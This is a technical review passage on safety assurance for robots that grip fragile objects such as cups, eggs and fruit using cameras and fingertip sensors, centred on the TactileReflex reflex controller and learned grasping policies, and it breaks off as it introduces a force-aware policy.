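# Safety Assurance for Robots That Handle Fragile Objects by Sight and Touch

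## Gripping fragile things, and what safety assurance means

Robots that handle fragile objects pick up, carry and put down things that a modest squeeze or a short fall will ruin, such as soft fruit, eggs, thin plastic cups and laboratory glass. They work on farms, in warehouses and in laboratories. Many use cameras to locate the object and guide the hand to it, and touch sensors in the fingers to measure what happens after the hand closes. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that an outsider can check, that such a robot keeps harm within acceptable bounds.

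"Harm" here means either item damage or injury. Item damage is harm to the object in the robot's hand, such as crushing, bruising, cracking or dropping it. Injury is harm to a person, whether from the robot itself or from something it breaks or drops. A company can have excellent evidence about item damage, such as bruised peaches, without having any about injury.

### The grip window

The simplest gripper has two fingers that close on an object from opposite sides. Each finger presses with a normal force N, a force at right angles to the surface. Friction at that finger can then carry a load of at most μN, where μ, the coefficient of friction, expresses how well the two surfaces hold each other. Two fingers carry 2μN between them. That has to cover the object's weight, which is its mass m times the acceleration of gravity g, plus the extra force needed to accelerate it upwards at a rate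 a. So 2μN must be at least m(g + a), or, for each finger:

N ≥ m(g + a) / (2μ)

The lower edge of the grip window is the least force that keeps the object from slipping. The upper edge is the force at which the object crushes, cracks or bruises, and a good grip stays between the two.

The range of safe grip forces can be narrow. In an illustrative example, a 100 g object with μ = 0.5 is crushed at 2 N per finger. Holding it still takes 0.98 N per finger, and lifting it with an upward acceleration of 5 m/s² takes 1.48 N, which leaves a margin of 0.52 N. At about 10.2 m/s², the force needed to prevent slipping reaches the crushing force, so no grip force is safe. Lower friction also narrows the range. If the surface is wet and μ falls to 0.25, holding the object still takes 1.96 N, which leaves a margin of 0.04 N.

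The controller then has to bring the grip force inside the window. Suppose the gap between the fingers closes at 20 mm/s, and the object and finger pads have a combined stiffness of 500 N/m. The force then rises by 0.02 × 500 = 10 N every second. If the controller reads its sensors and corrects the grip 12 times a second (12 Hz), the force rises 0.83 N between readings, which is more than the width of the window. A reading of 1.45 N, just short of enough, becomes 2.28 N one cycle later, and the object has already given way. At 25 Hz the force rises only 0.40 N per cycle, so the same reading leads to an acceptable 1.85 N, with 0.15 N to spare for delays in the sensor and motor. The lower rate is realistic. *TactileReflex* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran a touch controller for plastic cups at about 12 Hz.

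Closing more slowly also helps, but it takes longer. In *Enabling Robot Manipulation of Soft and Rigid Objects with Vision-based Tactile Sensors*, Welle, Lippi and colleagues (2023) closed their gripper at 1.5 mm/s, which would raise the force on the spring above by only 0.06 N per 12 Hz cycle. Their robot lifted a raw egg and a plastic glass, and pulled grapes from their stems, with no prior knowledge of any object's stiffness or strength. Lifting the egg took 68 seconds on average over three trials.

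*ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) computes both edges of the window for everyday objects in simulation, using published measurements of materials such as eggshell and fruit flesh. The forces below are in newtons per finger, and the lifting force does not account for acceleration.

| Object | Least force to lift | Median force that damages |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 0.43 | 5.05 |
| Strawberry | 0.15 | 6.40 |
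| Paper cup (the weaker of two) | 0.01 | 1.79 |
| Walnut | 0.10 | 63.50 |

These windows are wider than the one in the worked example, but they somewhat overstate the robot's safety margin. The damaging force depends on where the fingers land, and in half the grasps of an egg it is below 5.05 N. The criterion for soft fruit allows some local damage. Nobody has yet checked the predictions against real robots and eggs, and the method leaves out drops and knocks.

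The upper edge is also hard to observe. Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, gripped apples and then imaged them under special lighting, which revealed bruises below the skin that were invisible to the eye. A banana's bruise appeared a day later. A trial that checks fruit only by eye, right after the gripper releases it, will therefore undercount damage.

Beveridge and Nayar also refine the lower edge. Soft objects flatten against the finger, and the larger contact area A helps hold them, so the holding condition becomes μF + τA = mg, where F is the total grip force and τ is the shear strength of the contact. The simple formula therefore overestimates the force needed to hold a soft, light object such as a peach, which the extra force can damage.

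### What cameras supply and what only touch supplies

Beveridge and Nayar divide a grasp into four phases: observe, approach, grip and lift. Cameras are used mostly in the first two. They show what kind of object it is, its shape and its position, and a program can then look up typical values for the weight, stiffness and friction of that kind of object. Cameras can also show a person stepping into the robot's reach, which a fingertip sensor can't detect until contact.

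Camera images become much less useful once the fingers touch the object. The fingers hide the part of the surface that matters, and a program can infer force only indirectly, from the movement the images record. Images also don't show weight. In *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026), robots picked up a can that looked the same whether it was empty or loaded with marbles. Controllers trained on camera images alone tended to settle on one average finger gap for both cans, while those with touch learned a separate gap for each. Adding a contact microphone to the finger raised success on the heavy can from six in ten to ten in ten. With the cheapest pressure pad, success fell from four in ten to three in ten because the pad itself was slippery.

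People are in much the same position. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe older experiments in which people with numbed fingertips squeezed some objects far too hard and dropped others, even though they could see their hands. A hand with normal sensation tightens about 74 milliseconds after a tiny slip, before the person is aware of it. Even the fastest visually guided corrections take roughly 100 milliseconds or more.

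Beveridge and Nayar measured what sight and touch each contribute to grip control in 5,000 simulated pick-ups of fruit and vegetables. With a constant force of 3 N per finger, the gripper almost never dropped anything but applied an average of 2.07 N more than necessary. Choosing the force from the average properties of the kind of fruit, which is roughly what sight can offer, cut the excess to 0.22 N, with a success rate of 89 per cent. Their own controller, which starts from those averages and corrects them by touch at 250 Hz, had an excess of 0.21 N and a success rate of 95 per cent, though the uncertainty ranges of the 89 and 95 per cent figures overlap. Adding a 25 per cent safety margin raised success to 99 per cent and the excess to 0.61 N. Touch reduces the trade-off between dropping and squeezing but does not remove it, partly because friction is still hard to estimate. The controller's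 friction estimates correlated only weakly (0.28) with the true values.

A robot doesn't need a friction estimate if it detects slip early enough. In the early stage, called incipient slip, the rim of the contact starts to slide while the centre still sticks. Hu, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) measured this stage in *Learning to detect slip through tactile estimation of the contact force field*, using a soft gel pad with 63 printed dots and a camera behind it. The dots shift together in a firm grip but by unequal amounts when slip begins, which causes a jump in a measure of their disorder. A classifier that used this jump labelled slip correctly in about 96 per cent of samples across ten objects.

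### Kinds of tactile sensor

A tactile sensor in the fingers measures contact. Zhang and Deng compare the main families of tactile sensors, none of which combines fine detail, high speed and a full measurement of force. "Shear" in the table is force along the surface, the part of the load that friction carries.

| Kind | How it works | Typical speed | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piezoresistive | Pressure lowers the resistance of a soft conductor | Tens of Hz | Reading depends on past loads; no shear |
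| Capacitive | Pressure narrows the gap between two electrodes | About 100 Hz | Electrical interference; little or no shear |
| Barometric | Air-pressure chips sit inside rubber | Over 100 Hz | Coarse; no shear |
| Magnetic | A magnetised skin deforms above magnetic-field sensors | Hundreds of Hz | Drifts as the skin ages |
| Piezoelectric | A film gives a voltage when strained | Thousands of Hz | No response to steady pressure |
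| Camera behind gel | A small camera films a lit gel as it deforms | 30–60 Hz | Bulky and slow; the gel wears out |

Gel-and-camera sensors give by far the most detail, down to hundredths of a millimetre, and their output suits software built for ordinary images. Arrays of separate sensing points can be faster and easier to spread over a curved finger, as *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) points out. More detail does not always improve handling. Zorin and colleagues tested six sensors priced from 5 to 965 dollars, with ten or twenty trials per controller, and found no clear advantage for the high-resolution ones in coarse tasks.

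For assurance, the sensors' weaknesses matter more than their resolution, because a force limit is only as reliable as the force reading it uses. The first weakness is calibration, the step that converts a raw signal into newtons. In capacitive sensors, the relation between signal and force is curved and differs from unit to unit, according to *PanoTac* (2026), so each sensor has to be calibrated separately. Magnetic skins can be seriously disturbed by outside magnetic fields, according to *Tactile Robotics* (2025). A nearby motor or steel shelf might be enough to cause this.

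Drift is a change in a sensor's reading while the true force stays constant. When Zorin and colleagues pressed and released their sensors 60 times over an hour, the resting value of one resistive array shifted gradually and a magnetic sensor drifted steadily. Gels can also take time to spring back after the object has gone, and Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics*, advise calibrating them at the speeds and holding times expected in use. In the worked example, a drift of half a newton in the zero point uses up nearly the whole window.

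Lag has a similar effect. Under a steady press in Zorin and colleagues' rig, a simple resistive pad took 0.017 seconds to reach 90 per cent of its full reading, a gel-and-camera sensor took 0.13 seconds, and a liquid-metal sensor took more than a second. If the gel sensor responds like a simple smoothing filter, then when the force rises at 10 N per second, its reading is more than half a newton below the true force.

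Gel-based touch sensors also wear out. In *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation*, Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson (2026) tested two commercial gel sensors, the GelSight Mini and the DIGIT. The sensors' surfaces ruptured after 24 to 30 seconds of sanding, or after 25 to 35 minutes (about 1,100 to 1,600 presses) under a probe that pressed 45 times a minute. A new fingertip with a polyurethane film survived at least five days of the same pressing. The probe pressed with 39 N, many times the force needed to grip a strawberry, so the test compares the sensors' durability but does not predict how long they would last on a packing line. Such sensors have no accepted durability standard.

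### Learned policies and action chunks

A growing share of robots turn these sensor readings into movement with a learned policy, a neural network usually trained on human demonstrations. Nearly all such policies output positions for the fingers to move to, as Zhang and Deng explain. A lower-level motor controller then pushes towards the target position with a torque that grows with the remaining distance, until something yields or a limit stops it. A target slightly inside a stiff object therefore produces a large force. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) treats this difficulty as basic to the whole field.

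The training data make the problem worse because standard demonstrations often record the gripper as either open or closed. The policies that Park and colleagues tested mostly commanded one extreme or the other, whatever the object. On one simulated platform, ten publicly available policies completed 48.3 per cent of tasks with the more delicate objects, but 13.5 per cent without exceeding a damage threshold. For the egg, the figures were 45 and 0.8 per cent. Park and colleagues then retrained one policy with finger positions suited to each kind of object. The share of tasks it completed safely rose from 13.9 to 25 per cent, but the share it completed at all fell from 70.8 to 38.9 per cent.

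The other difficulty is timing, because a large network needs 50 to 300 milliseconds to compute its output, which is too long for smooth motion. Designers therefore have it produce an action chunk, a short run of movements that the robot carries out before the policy takes new sensor readings. In Zorin and colleagues' set-up, the policy predicts 64 steps and executes the first 32 at 20 Hz, so the robot moves for 1.6 seconds without a new decision. A gripper that kept closing at the rate in the worked example would add 16 N of force in that time.

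One remedy is to add a reflex controller beneath the policy. It follows simple fixed rules to adjust the grip from touch alone, and it runs faster than the policy. The policy can then stay slow, provided that the reflex controller can override the policy's gripper commands.

### Item damage and injury

The literature uses "safe" for both protections. *Control Architecture for Safe Grasping of Fragile Objects* (2026) applies the word to a controller that searches for the least holding force to avoid damaging the object. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, define physical safety as covering harm to people, the robot, the objects it handles and the surroundings. This broad definition is reasonable for a survey, but in an argument about a particular machine it can lead readers to mistake evidence about one kind of harm for evidence about another.

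Protecting the object and protecting people involve different forces and different parts of the robot. A grip force of 2 N that ruins a ripe raspberry would not harm a fingertip. Contact limits, the greatest force or pressure a robot may exert on a given part of the human body, are far higher and fall under the robot standard ISO 10218. A gripper can also hold an egg perfectly while the robot arm's elbow hits someone's head, a collision that sensors in the fingers would not detect.

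Still, item damage can lead to injury. Broken glass can cut the person who clears it up, or end up in food. A cracked vial can leak a corrosive or toxic chemical, and a heavy bottle that slips from a raised gripper can land on someone's foot. Crushed goods can jam the machine, and a worker then has to go inside the fence to clear it. Park and colleagues give the risk from fragments as one reason to test in simulation first. A failed grip may therefore endanger people or only damage stock, depending on what the gripper holds and who is below it.

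Protecting people and protecting the object sometimes conflict. A robot that stops hard to avoid a person puts an extra load on its grip. If the hand in the worked example is moving down and decelerates at 15 m/s², each finger must press with 2.48 N to hold an object that crushes at 2 N. Whether the gripper opens after the stop is also a choice, because opening frees a trapped finger but drops the flask. Moving more slowly is one of the few measures that helps protect both, since it softens any collision with a person and lowers the grip force the object needs.

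### The vocabulary of assurance

Verification means showing, by proof, analysis or test, that a system meets a stated requirement. For example, an engineer can verify a 2 N force limit by closing a gripper on a force gauge a thousand times and checking that no reading exceeds the limit. Kim and colleagues sort the evidence for such claims into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results. A formal guarantee covers every case that its mathematical model covers, but fails where the model is wrong. A run of successful trials doesn't depend on such a model, but is evidence mainly for conditions like those of the trials. Kim and colleagues add that a high rate of task success is not safety evidence unless somebody ties it to a specific hazard.

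Engineers often verify safety filters, programs that check each command and change any that would break a stated limit. For example, a filter might cut a commanded force of 3 N to 2 N. With a good enough model of the contact, engineers can prove that the filter keeps the force below its limit.

Machine safety engineers use a narrower term, "safety function", for a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as the circuit that stops the arm when somebody opens the gate of its enclosure. The control loop that keeps the gripper from bruising a strawberry is not a safety function, because its failure would only damage the fruit. The same loop may well become one when the gripper holds a flask of acid, even though its code is unchanged.

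The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. The grade, called the performance level, runs from a (lowest) to e (highest). A designer who finds that a failed stop could crush a worker's hand might require level d for the stop function. The performance level does not measure how gently the robot handles fruit.

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a robot that packs glass jars beside people, the claims might be that the arm stops before it can strike anyone, that the grip force stays within its safe range, and that any jar that still breaks does so inside a closed tray. Test records or a proof would support each claim. The argument applies only to the stated use. If the owner moves the same robot from jam jars to bottles of solvent, the tray no longer contains the harm,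 and the argument needs new evidence.

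## A plastic cup held by a fast touch controller

A disposable plastic cup can weigh as little as 3.5 g, with a wall about 0.3 mm thick. Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Better Curriculum*, put loads on such a cup and found that it visibly deformed at about 0.5 N. A sustained load of a little under 1 N bent it so badly that someone had to reshape it by hand. Those figures give a rough upper limit for the grip window, and the lower limit depends on what is in the cup. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each of two fingers must press with 0.03 N to hold the cup empty, 0.48 N with 45 ml of water in it, and 0.92 N with 90 ml, which is close to the load that badly bent the cup. A tackier finger pad, with a coefficient of 1, would halve the force needed in each case.

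TactileReflex, a reflex controller published in May 2026, is designed to hold this kind of cup without data on the cup's weight, friction or strength. On every cycle, it sends the gripper a finger position and an "effort", a motor setting in the gripper's own units that starts near 1,200 and cannot exceed 5,000. It does not control the arm.

### What the fingertip cameras measure

Each finger has a gel-and-camera sensor. The program compares the current image with one of the untouched gel and treats the pixels that have changed by more than the usual noise as the contact patch. It computes three quantities from this patch.

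Contact intensity is a weighted measure of how much the patch's brightness has changed, and it grows as the finger presses harder. Shear is the vertical movement of the patch. The program estimates it by optical flow, a standard method for tracking how each part of an image shifts, and takes the median so that the size of the patch has little effect. The centre of pressure is the balance point of the contact, measured in pixels. It moves when the load on the fingers changes, such as when someone takes part of the cup's weight.

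Shear was the easiest of these to carry over between objects. While the gripper held a cup still, noise in the shear reading was almost identical for the soft cup and a rigid measuring cup, and about the same at both fingers. Contact intensity was three to four times higher on the rigid cup, and it differed by a factor of up to ten between the left and right fingers because a cup rarely sits evenly between them.

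### Three rules and their order

When the shear at either finger reaches 0.20, the anti-slip rule adds 300 to the effort and moves the fingers slightly closer together. The rule can only tighten the grip, so a gripper with no other rule would squeeze harder after every disturbance than before it.

The release rule loosens the grip when both fingers are in contact, the shear is quiet and the centre of pressure has shifted in the direction associated with a lighter load. It opens the fingers a little and lowers the effort, but never below the effort at which the hold began.

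The force protection rule applies when the contact intensity at either finger exceeds a limit, which is 45 for the soft cup. The rule reduces the effort by 400, but again never below the starting level.

The order of the program gives protection the highest priority and release the lowest. The program checks for slip first and considers release only if it finds none. It applies the protection rule last, correcting whatever command the other rules have produced.

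The step sizes matter as well as the order, because a cup can slide and be over-squeezed at the same moment, and both rules then apply in the same cycle. The effort changes by +300 − 400 = −100, so the grip loosens. If the step sizes were swapped, the effort would rise by 100 per cycle, or about 1,200 per second at 12 Hz, and the gripper would reach its ceiling even though the protection rule was active the whole time.

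This ranking treats dropping the cup as better than crushing it, which is sensible for a cup of water. The opposite ranking would protect people better if the robot were holding a thick-walled bottle of acid, which breaks when it falls but easily survives a hard squeeze.

Suppose the gripper is holding the soft cup at an effort of 1,200 when somebody pulls the cup downwards. The next images show a shear of 0.26 at the left finger and 0.09 at the right, with a contact intensity of 30. Because the shear at one finger is above 0.20, the program raises the effort to 1,500 and closes the fingers slightly. The contact intensity is below 45, so the protection rule leaves the command unchanged and the program sends it to the gripper. On the next cycle, the shear is 0.24 and the contact intensity has risen to 47. The program raises the effort to 1,800 because of the shear, but the protection rule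 lowers it to 1,400 before the command is sent. When the pull ends, the shear falls below 0.12 and the centre of pressure shifts by more than 10 pixels, so the release rule brings the effort back towards 1,200.

The controller tightens faster than it loosens, because the anti-slip rule uses the latest shear reading while the other two rules use readings smoothed over several frames. Suppose the smoothing gives the newest frame a weight of 0.3, and the contact intensity jumps from 30 to 60. The smoothed value is 39 after one frame and 45.3 after two, so protection starts on the second frame, about 0.17 seconds after the jump.

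The designers tested the anti-slip rule by removing a block that supported the cup, which suddenly put the cup's whole weight on the fingers. The controller responded in 170 to 340 milliseconds in every trial. This was slower than a human hand, which responds in about 74 milliseconds, but fast enough that no cup fell.

### From sensor noise to thresholds

The thresholds come from a calibration that takes about two minutes. The gripper holds the object still while the program records how much each reading fluctuates, and then a person changes the load. A percentile of the recorded noise becomes a threshold. The 95th percentile, for example, is the value that 95 per cent of the readings stay below.

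| Threshold | Where it comes from | Soft cup | Rigid cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip (shear) | Just above the noise, and no higher than the weakest slip seen | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Quiet (shear) | About the 95th percentile in a still hold | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Protection (contact intensity) | 99.9th percentile in a still hold | 45 | 100 |
| Release (shift in centre of pressure) | Loads that a person reduces by hand | −10.0 pixels | −3.5 pixels |

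The slip threshold was the same for both cups, and the quiet threshold was nearly the same. The protection threshold, the release threshold and the contact intensity at which the fingers stop closing at the start of a grasp (1.3 for the soft cup, 5.5 for the rigid one) all depend on the material. A new kind of object therefore needs a new calibration. A robot that handled both cups would also have to identify each one before gripping it, because the rigid cup's limit of 100 would protect the soft cup very little.

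The method avoids the work of measuring forces, but the protection threshold of 45 only describes a calm hold on a soft cup. It is not directly related to the force at which the cup buckles, and it would be too high if the gripper squeezed too hard during calibration. The designers set the slip threshold at 0.20 after seeing that the weakest slip in their data measured 0.2006, so a slightly gentler slip would have gone undetected. This choice partly explains why the threshold caught every slip in that data, more than 100 of them, and gave no false alarms in about 6,500 still frames.

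### Removing rules, and pouring water

The designers tested whether all three rules were necessary by repeating a fixed sequence on the soft cup with different rules switched on. The robot lifted the cup, and then a person pulled it down, pressed and released it, and pushed it sideways. A trial succeeded if the cup neither fell nor deformed permanently.

| Rules switched on | Successes | Mean peak contact intensity |
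|---|---|---|
| Anti-slip only | 0 of 5 | 63.0 |
| Anti-slip and protection | 0 of 5 | 70.4 |
| Anti-slip and release | 1 of 5 | 70.5 |
| All three | 5 of 5 | 67.3 |

No cup fell in any of the 20 trials, so every failure was a crushed cup. With the anti-slip rule alone, the effort climbed to 5,000 and stayed there. Adding the protection rule made the effort swing up and down, because that rule lowered it only after the contact intensity had passed the limit. Adding the release rule instead helped little, because a hard squeeze left too much residual shear for the rule to apply. With all three rules, protection loosened the squeeze enough for the shear to settle, and release could then loosen the squeeze further.

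The last column of the table is the most informative for assurance. With all three rules, contact intensity still peaked at 67 on average, about 50 per cent above the protection threshold of 45 and no lower than with the anti-slip rule alone. The cups probably survived because the controller shortened the hard squeezes. The controller thus begins to correct at the threshold, but contact intensity can still rise well past it.

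Pouring is a harder test because the load moves as the cup tilts. The robot replayed a movement that a person had taught it by guiding its arm. The controller was active in half of the trials. In the other half, the gripper kept the effort and position that the controller had reached after two seconds of holding the cup upright. All ten attempts with the fixed grip failed. The cup never fell, but it rotated between the fingers until its mouth no longer faced the container. With the controller active, the robot succeeded in all five attempts with 45 ml of water and in four of five with 90 ml. In the one failure, the cup sat slightly off-centre and kept slipping until the gripper's effort reached its limit.

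The controller reduced slipping but did not stop it. It registered slip in 35 per cent of frames with the smaller volume and 42 per cent with the larger, compared with 42 and 63 per cent for the fixed grip. It kept the cup upright enough by raising the effort to between 4,200 and 5,000 during the pour. The designers call their fixed grip the fairest comparison because the controller had set it for each cup and volume, but it was a light grip suited to an upright cup. The result is good evidence that a grip that starts this light has to change during pouring, but the designers did not test a firmer constant grip.

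### Demonstrations made with the controller

A reflex controller can hold a cup, but it cannot find one, pick it up and put it somewhere else. Feng and colleagues turned to learned policies for that in September 2026. Their follow-up used the controller in a new role, to help a person produce the demonstrations from which a policy learns. They kept the controller's rules the same but raised its speed from about 12 to 25 Hz, mainly by reading the cameras in the background and processing the two fingers in parallel.

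An expert operator moved the robot's arm by moving a second, smaller arm. In manual mode the operator also controlled the gripper with coarse buttons. The operator could watch the cup directly and had a screen with live touch readings and slip warnings, but still had to interpret them and react in time. In assisted mode the operator only signalled "close" or "open", and the controller regulated the grip. The recordings contained the robot's actual movements, so the policies also learned to imitate the controller's small corrections. The policies received camera images and the robot's joint and gripper positions, but no touch readings.

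Feng and colleagues trained two policies. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) has 18 million parameters, while π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has more than two billion and also takes instructions in words. The team trained each policy on either 30 assisted demonstrations or 30 manual ones, which they picked from 100 because they looked successful on video. Each result below is out of 20 trials. "Loose" means the robot kept the cup, but the cup shifted, deformed or stood unsteadily.

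| Policy and training data | Stable | Loose | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, assisted | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| ACT, manual | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| ACT, manual, controller active in the trial | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| π0.5, assisted | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| π0.5, manual | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| π0.5, manual, controller active in the trial | 11 | 5 | 4 |

The difference between 95 per cent stable grasps and 15 or 5 per cent is far too large to be luck, even with 20 trials in each row. It remained when the team retrained each policy four more times from different random starting points. Video can't show how hard a gripper squeezes, so the manual demonstrations might have been worse than they looked. Feng and colleagues therefore collected another 100 manual demonstrations, this time with touch recordings, and kept the 30 with the best contact. ACT trained on these made 6 stable grasps in 20, more than the 3 in the first comparison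 but far fewer than the 19.

Other explanations remain possible. One person collected all the data, starting with the assisted demonstrations. Practice should have helped the later, manual ones, so the order probably doesn't explain the result, but a second operator would have strengthened the evidence. Five members of the team judged the outcomes from video, without measuring force. On a paper cup that neither version of π0.5 was trained on, the assisted version made 8 stable grasps in 10 attempts and the manual version made 3. Feng and colleagues treat that difference as exploratory because it could be due to chance.

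Before settling on assisted demonstrations, Feng and colleagues tried giving the two fingertip sensor images directly to the policy, as if they came from extra cameras. ACT got much worse and often could no longer pick up and place the cup. π0.5 could still do the task but showed no clear improvement. The team suspects that raw touch images are too noisy to add this simply, but did not establish the cause. These were side experiments with a small data set, so they provide little evidence about better designed ways of combining sight and touch.

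### A push between two decisions

The policies had learned undisturbed grasps from the assisted demonstrations. To test the effect of a disturbance, Feng and colleagues had a second person push the cup sideways with a stick while the robot was putting it down. They used π0.5 with assisted training, which had made 19 stable grasps in 20 trials without a push. With the push, the policy lost the cup in 9 of 20 trials on its own and in none with the controller running beneath it. Over all five training runs, the policy alone lost 47 cups in 100 trials, and the policy with the controller lost one.

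In the combined arrangement, the policy keeps control of the arm, and the program treats its gripper output only as a request to open or close. A close request hands the gripper to the controller. An open request takes effect only if the policy repeats it for several steps in a row, so a single stray command doesn't drop the cup.

Update rates explain much of the difference. π0.5 produces actions in chunks of ten steps, which the robot carries out at 20 steps per second. Including computing time, a new chunk arrives about every 0.57 seconds. The controller issues a new command every 0.04 seconds, or roughly 14 times per chunk. If the stick touches the cup just after a chunk has begun, the policy without the controller continues for half a second with finger positions it computed before the push.

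Touch sensors alone would not fix this. *TacForcing* (2026) and *RT$^2$C* (2026) both point out that a policy cannot react to a slip partway through a chunk if it reads the sensors only once per chunk.

The push test compared a fast controller that used touch with a slower policy that didn't, so it can't separate the effects of speed and touch. A wiping task in *Reactive Diffusion Policy* comes closer to separating them. A robot wiped handwriting off a surface and was scored from 0 to 1 on how much it removed. When somebody disturbed the task after contact, an ordinary slow policy scored 0.25, and adding touch did not help (0.15). A version with a fast layer that responded to touch between the slow decisions scored 0.50 with a gel-and-camera sensor and 0.80 with a force sensor.

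The faster layer can also be learned instead of following fixed rules. In *Touch Where It Matters*, Ba, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a small learned controller to adjust the gripper 60 times a second while a camera-based policy moved the arm. They compared three arrangements on six tasks, such as opening a tube and pouring from a flexible beaker, with 25 trials per task. The camera-based policy alone succeeded in 42.7 per cent of trials. Adding touch and force data to the policy's inputs raised that to 57.3 per cent, and the separate touch controller reached 82.7 per cent. The separate controller also ran twice as fast as the policy with touch, so the gain may come from its speed as well as from the division of labour.

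Ba and colleagues also found a limit to what a gripper can do by touch alone. In three tasks where the gripper had to squeeze a tool at the right moment, they removed the arm's position and speed from the controller's inputs. Failures rose from 12 to 32 in 75 trials, mostly because the gripper squeezed too early. A dropper leaked on its way to the dish, and a beaker spilled before it was over the container. TactileReflex has no information about the arm either, which matters little for holding a cup steady but would matter for a robot that dispenses a corrosive liquid.

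A reflex layer can work without touch sensors. Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, trained one in simulation that infers contact from how far the arm's joints lag behind their commands. With it, two robot hands lifted a 1 kg box even when commanded to positions as much as 17.5 cm inside its sides. The simulated force on each palm stayed at or below 2 N, the limit used in training. An ordinary controller pressed harder as the commanded positions went deeper, and at 17.5 cm the real robot's arms shook violently and the lift failed. Unlike TactileReflex, this method has a force limit in newtons, but the real robot had no force sensors, so nobody has confirmed the 2 N limit outside simulation.

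The MIT Biomimetic Robotics Lab's *Reflexive Control for Manipulation* gives another reason for the layered design. The higher-level planner can work with simpler plans, and the fingers can attempt a grasp several times in less time than it would take to compute a new plan.

### Slip control with more than two fingers

Tightening a grip is easy with two opposed fingers. If both press harder by the same amount, the added forces cancel and the object stays where it is. With three or more fingers in uneven positions, equal increases can push the object out of place. Suppose two fingers press on one side of a box and a third presses on the opposite side. If each finger adds 1 N, a net force of 1 N pushes the box towards the third finger. If the pair add 0.5 N each and the third finger adds 1 N, the grip tightens and the box stays still.

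Engineers call such balanced sets of forces internal forces. They write the contact forces of all the fingers as one list, f. Multiplying f by a table of numbers G, called the grasp matrix, gives the total force and torque the fingers apply to the object. An internal force is any f for which Gf = 0.

In *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping*, Ayral, Aloui and Grossard (2026) built a reflex controller for a four-fingered gripper on this principle. One layer of sensors in the fingers detects the vibrations of a slip, and another locates the contacts, from which the program computes G. When a slip begins, the program searches for a set of internal forces that presses the fingers inwards, adds little sideways force and spreads the load evenly. The search takes about 4 milliseconds and needs no estimate of friction or model of the object.

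On recorded data, the detector recognised a slip about 20 milliseconds after it began. The complete system was much slower because the prototype ran the detector outside the main controller and sent it data in blocks, which added a delay of 100 to 400 milliseconds. In the reported trials, the object moved between 3 and 20 mm before the grip stopped it. Because of the slow link, Ayral and colleagues also had to use one large increase in force per slip instead of several small ones, which would suit a fragile object better. Their calculation limits the force by what the motors can deliver and does not account for what the object can survive. They suggest gradual increases as future work. TactileReflex already makes these and has a protection rule, but its single command to two opposed fingers would not carry over to this hand.

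*High-Bandwidth Tactile-Reactive Control for Grasp Adjustment* (2026), also from the MIT laboratory, uses fast touch feedback to correct a grasp when the cameras have misjudged the object's position. The robot's arm and hand have 15 degrees of freedom.

### The claim to be a safety layer

TactileReflex describes its controller as a "plug-and-play safety layer" for learned policies and remote-controlled robots. This description has some support when it comes to protecting cups. The controller prevented nearly every loss in the push test, and its rules are few enough for an engineer to check one by one, which nobody can do with a network of two billion parameters. But anyone relying on it as a safety layer would still need several things that the experiments don't provide.

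Feng and colleagues state that their contact measure is not calibrated in newtons. They know roughly what force ruins the cup and what contact intensity triggers protection, but not how the two relate. So nobody can use their data to verify a limit in physical units, such as "the grip never exceeds 0.5 N", however many cups survive. Even if the measure were calibrated, wear or drift in the gel could later change the relation between force and image.

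A safety case would also need evidence about what happens when the controller itself fails. The controller runs as one ordinary process on a workstation, with no second, independent channel to take over if the program stalls. On each cycle, the faster version uses the latest available touch image without waiting for a new one. That keeps the loop regular, but if a fingertip camera froze, the program could keep processing the same image of a steady grip while the cup slid away or buckled. A check on the age of each image would catch this fault. For a safety function, an engineer would have to look for all such faults and show how the system responds to each.

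The two studies also tested a narrow range of objects: disposable plastic cups, a rigid measuring cup and, for the learned policies only, a paper cup. Wet glass, eggs and fruit differ from these in friction, stiffness and how they break. A plastic cup bends before it is ruined, which gives the protection rule a frame or two to act, whereas glass may crack with hardly any warning in the touch image.

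The controller also depends on the policy above it. When ACT had learned from manual demonstrations, it dropped 30 per cent of the cups in 20 trials with the controller, and the same share without it. The totals over all five training runs also matched, at 30 drops in 100 trials each. The controller did turn many loose grasps into stable ones, but it acts only on the gripper, and only after the policy has brought the fingers to the cup and commanded them to close. It cannot move the arm if the fingers are in the wrong place, and in half of those 20 trials the two fingers never achieved proper contact. On this evidence, a safety case could not rely on the controller to safeguard against an unreliable learned policy.

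All of these tests concern item damage, and neither study measured the risk of injury. If the gripper closed on somebody's finger and they tried to pull it out, the sensors would register shear and the anti-slip rule would tighten the grip. The protection rule would limit the squeeze only through a threshold set for a cup, and the gripper would open only after several consecutive "open" commands from a policy that has no touch input. Near people, the robot would need a separate way to stop the arm and free a trapped hand that works even when this program fails.

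## Learned policies that combine cameras with fingertip sensors

A reflex controller adjusts a grip that another system has chosen. In the cup study, a learned policy chose the grip from camera images, and one policy, ACT, performed worse when the team also gave it raw touch images. Other groups have had more success combining vision and touch in a policy. Their designs differ mainly in whether touch enters through the policy's inputs, a fast correction to its movements, or the command it sends to the gripper.

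### A policy that commands grip force

In *Tactile-Conditioned Diffusion Policy for Force-Aware Robotic Manipulation*, Helmut, Funk and colleagues (2025) describe FARM (Force-Aware Robotic Manipulation), a system that predicts how hard the robot should squeeze as well as where it should move.

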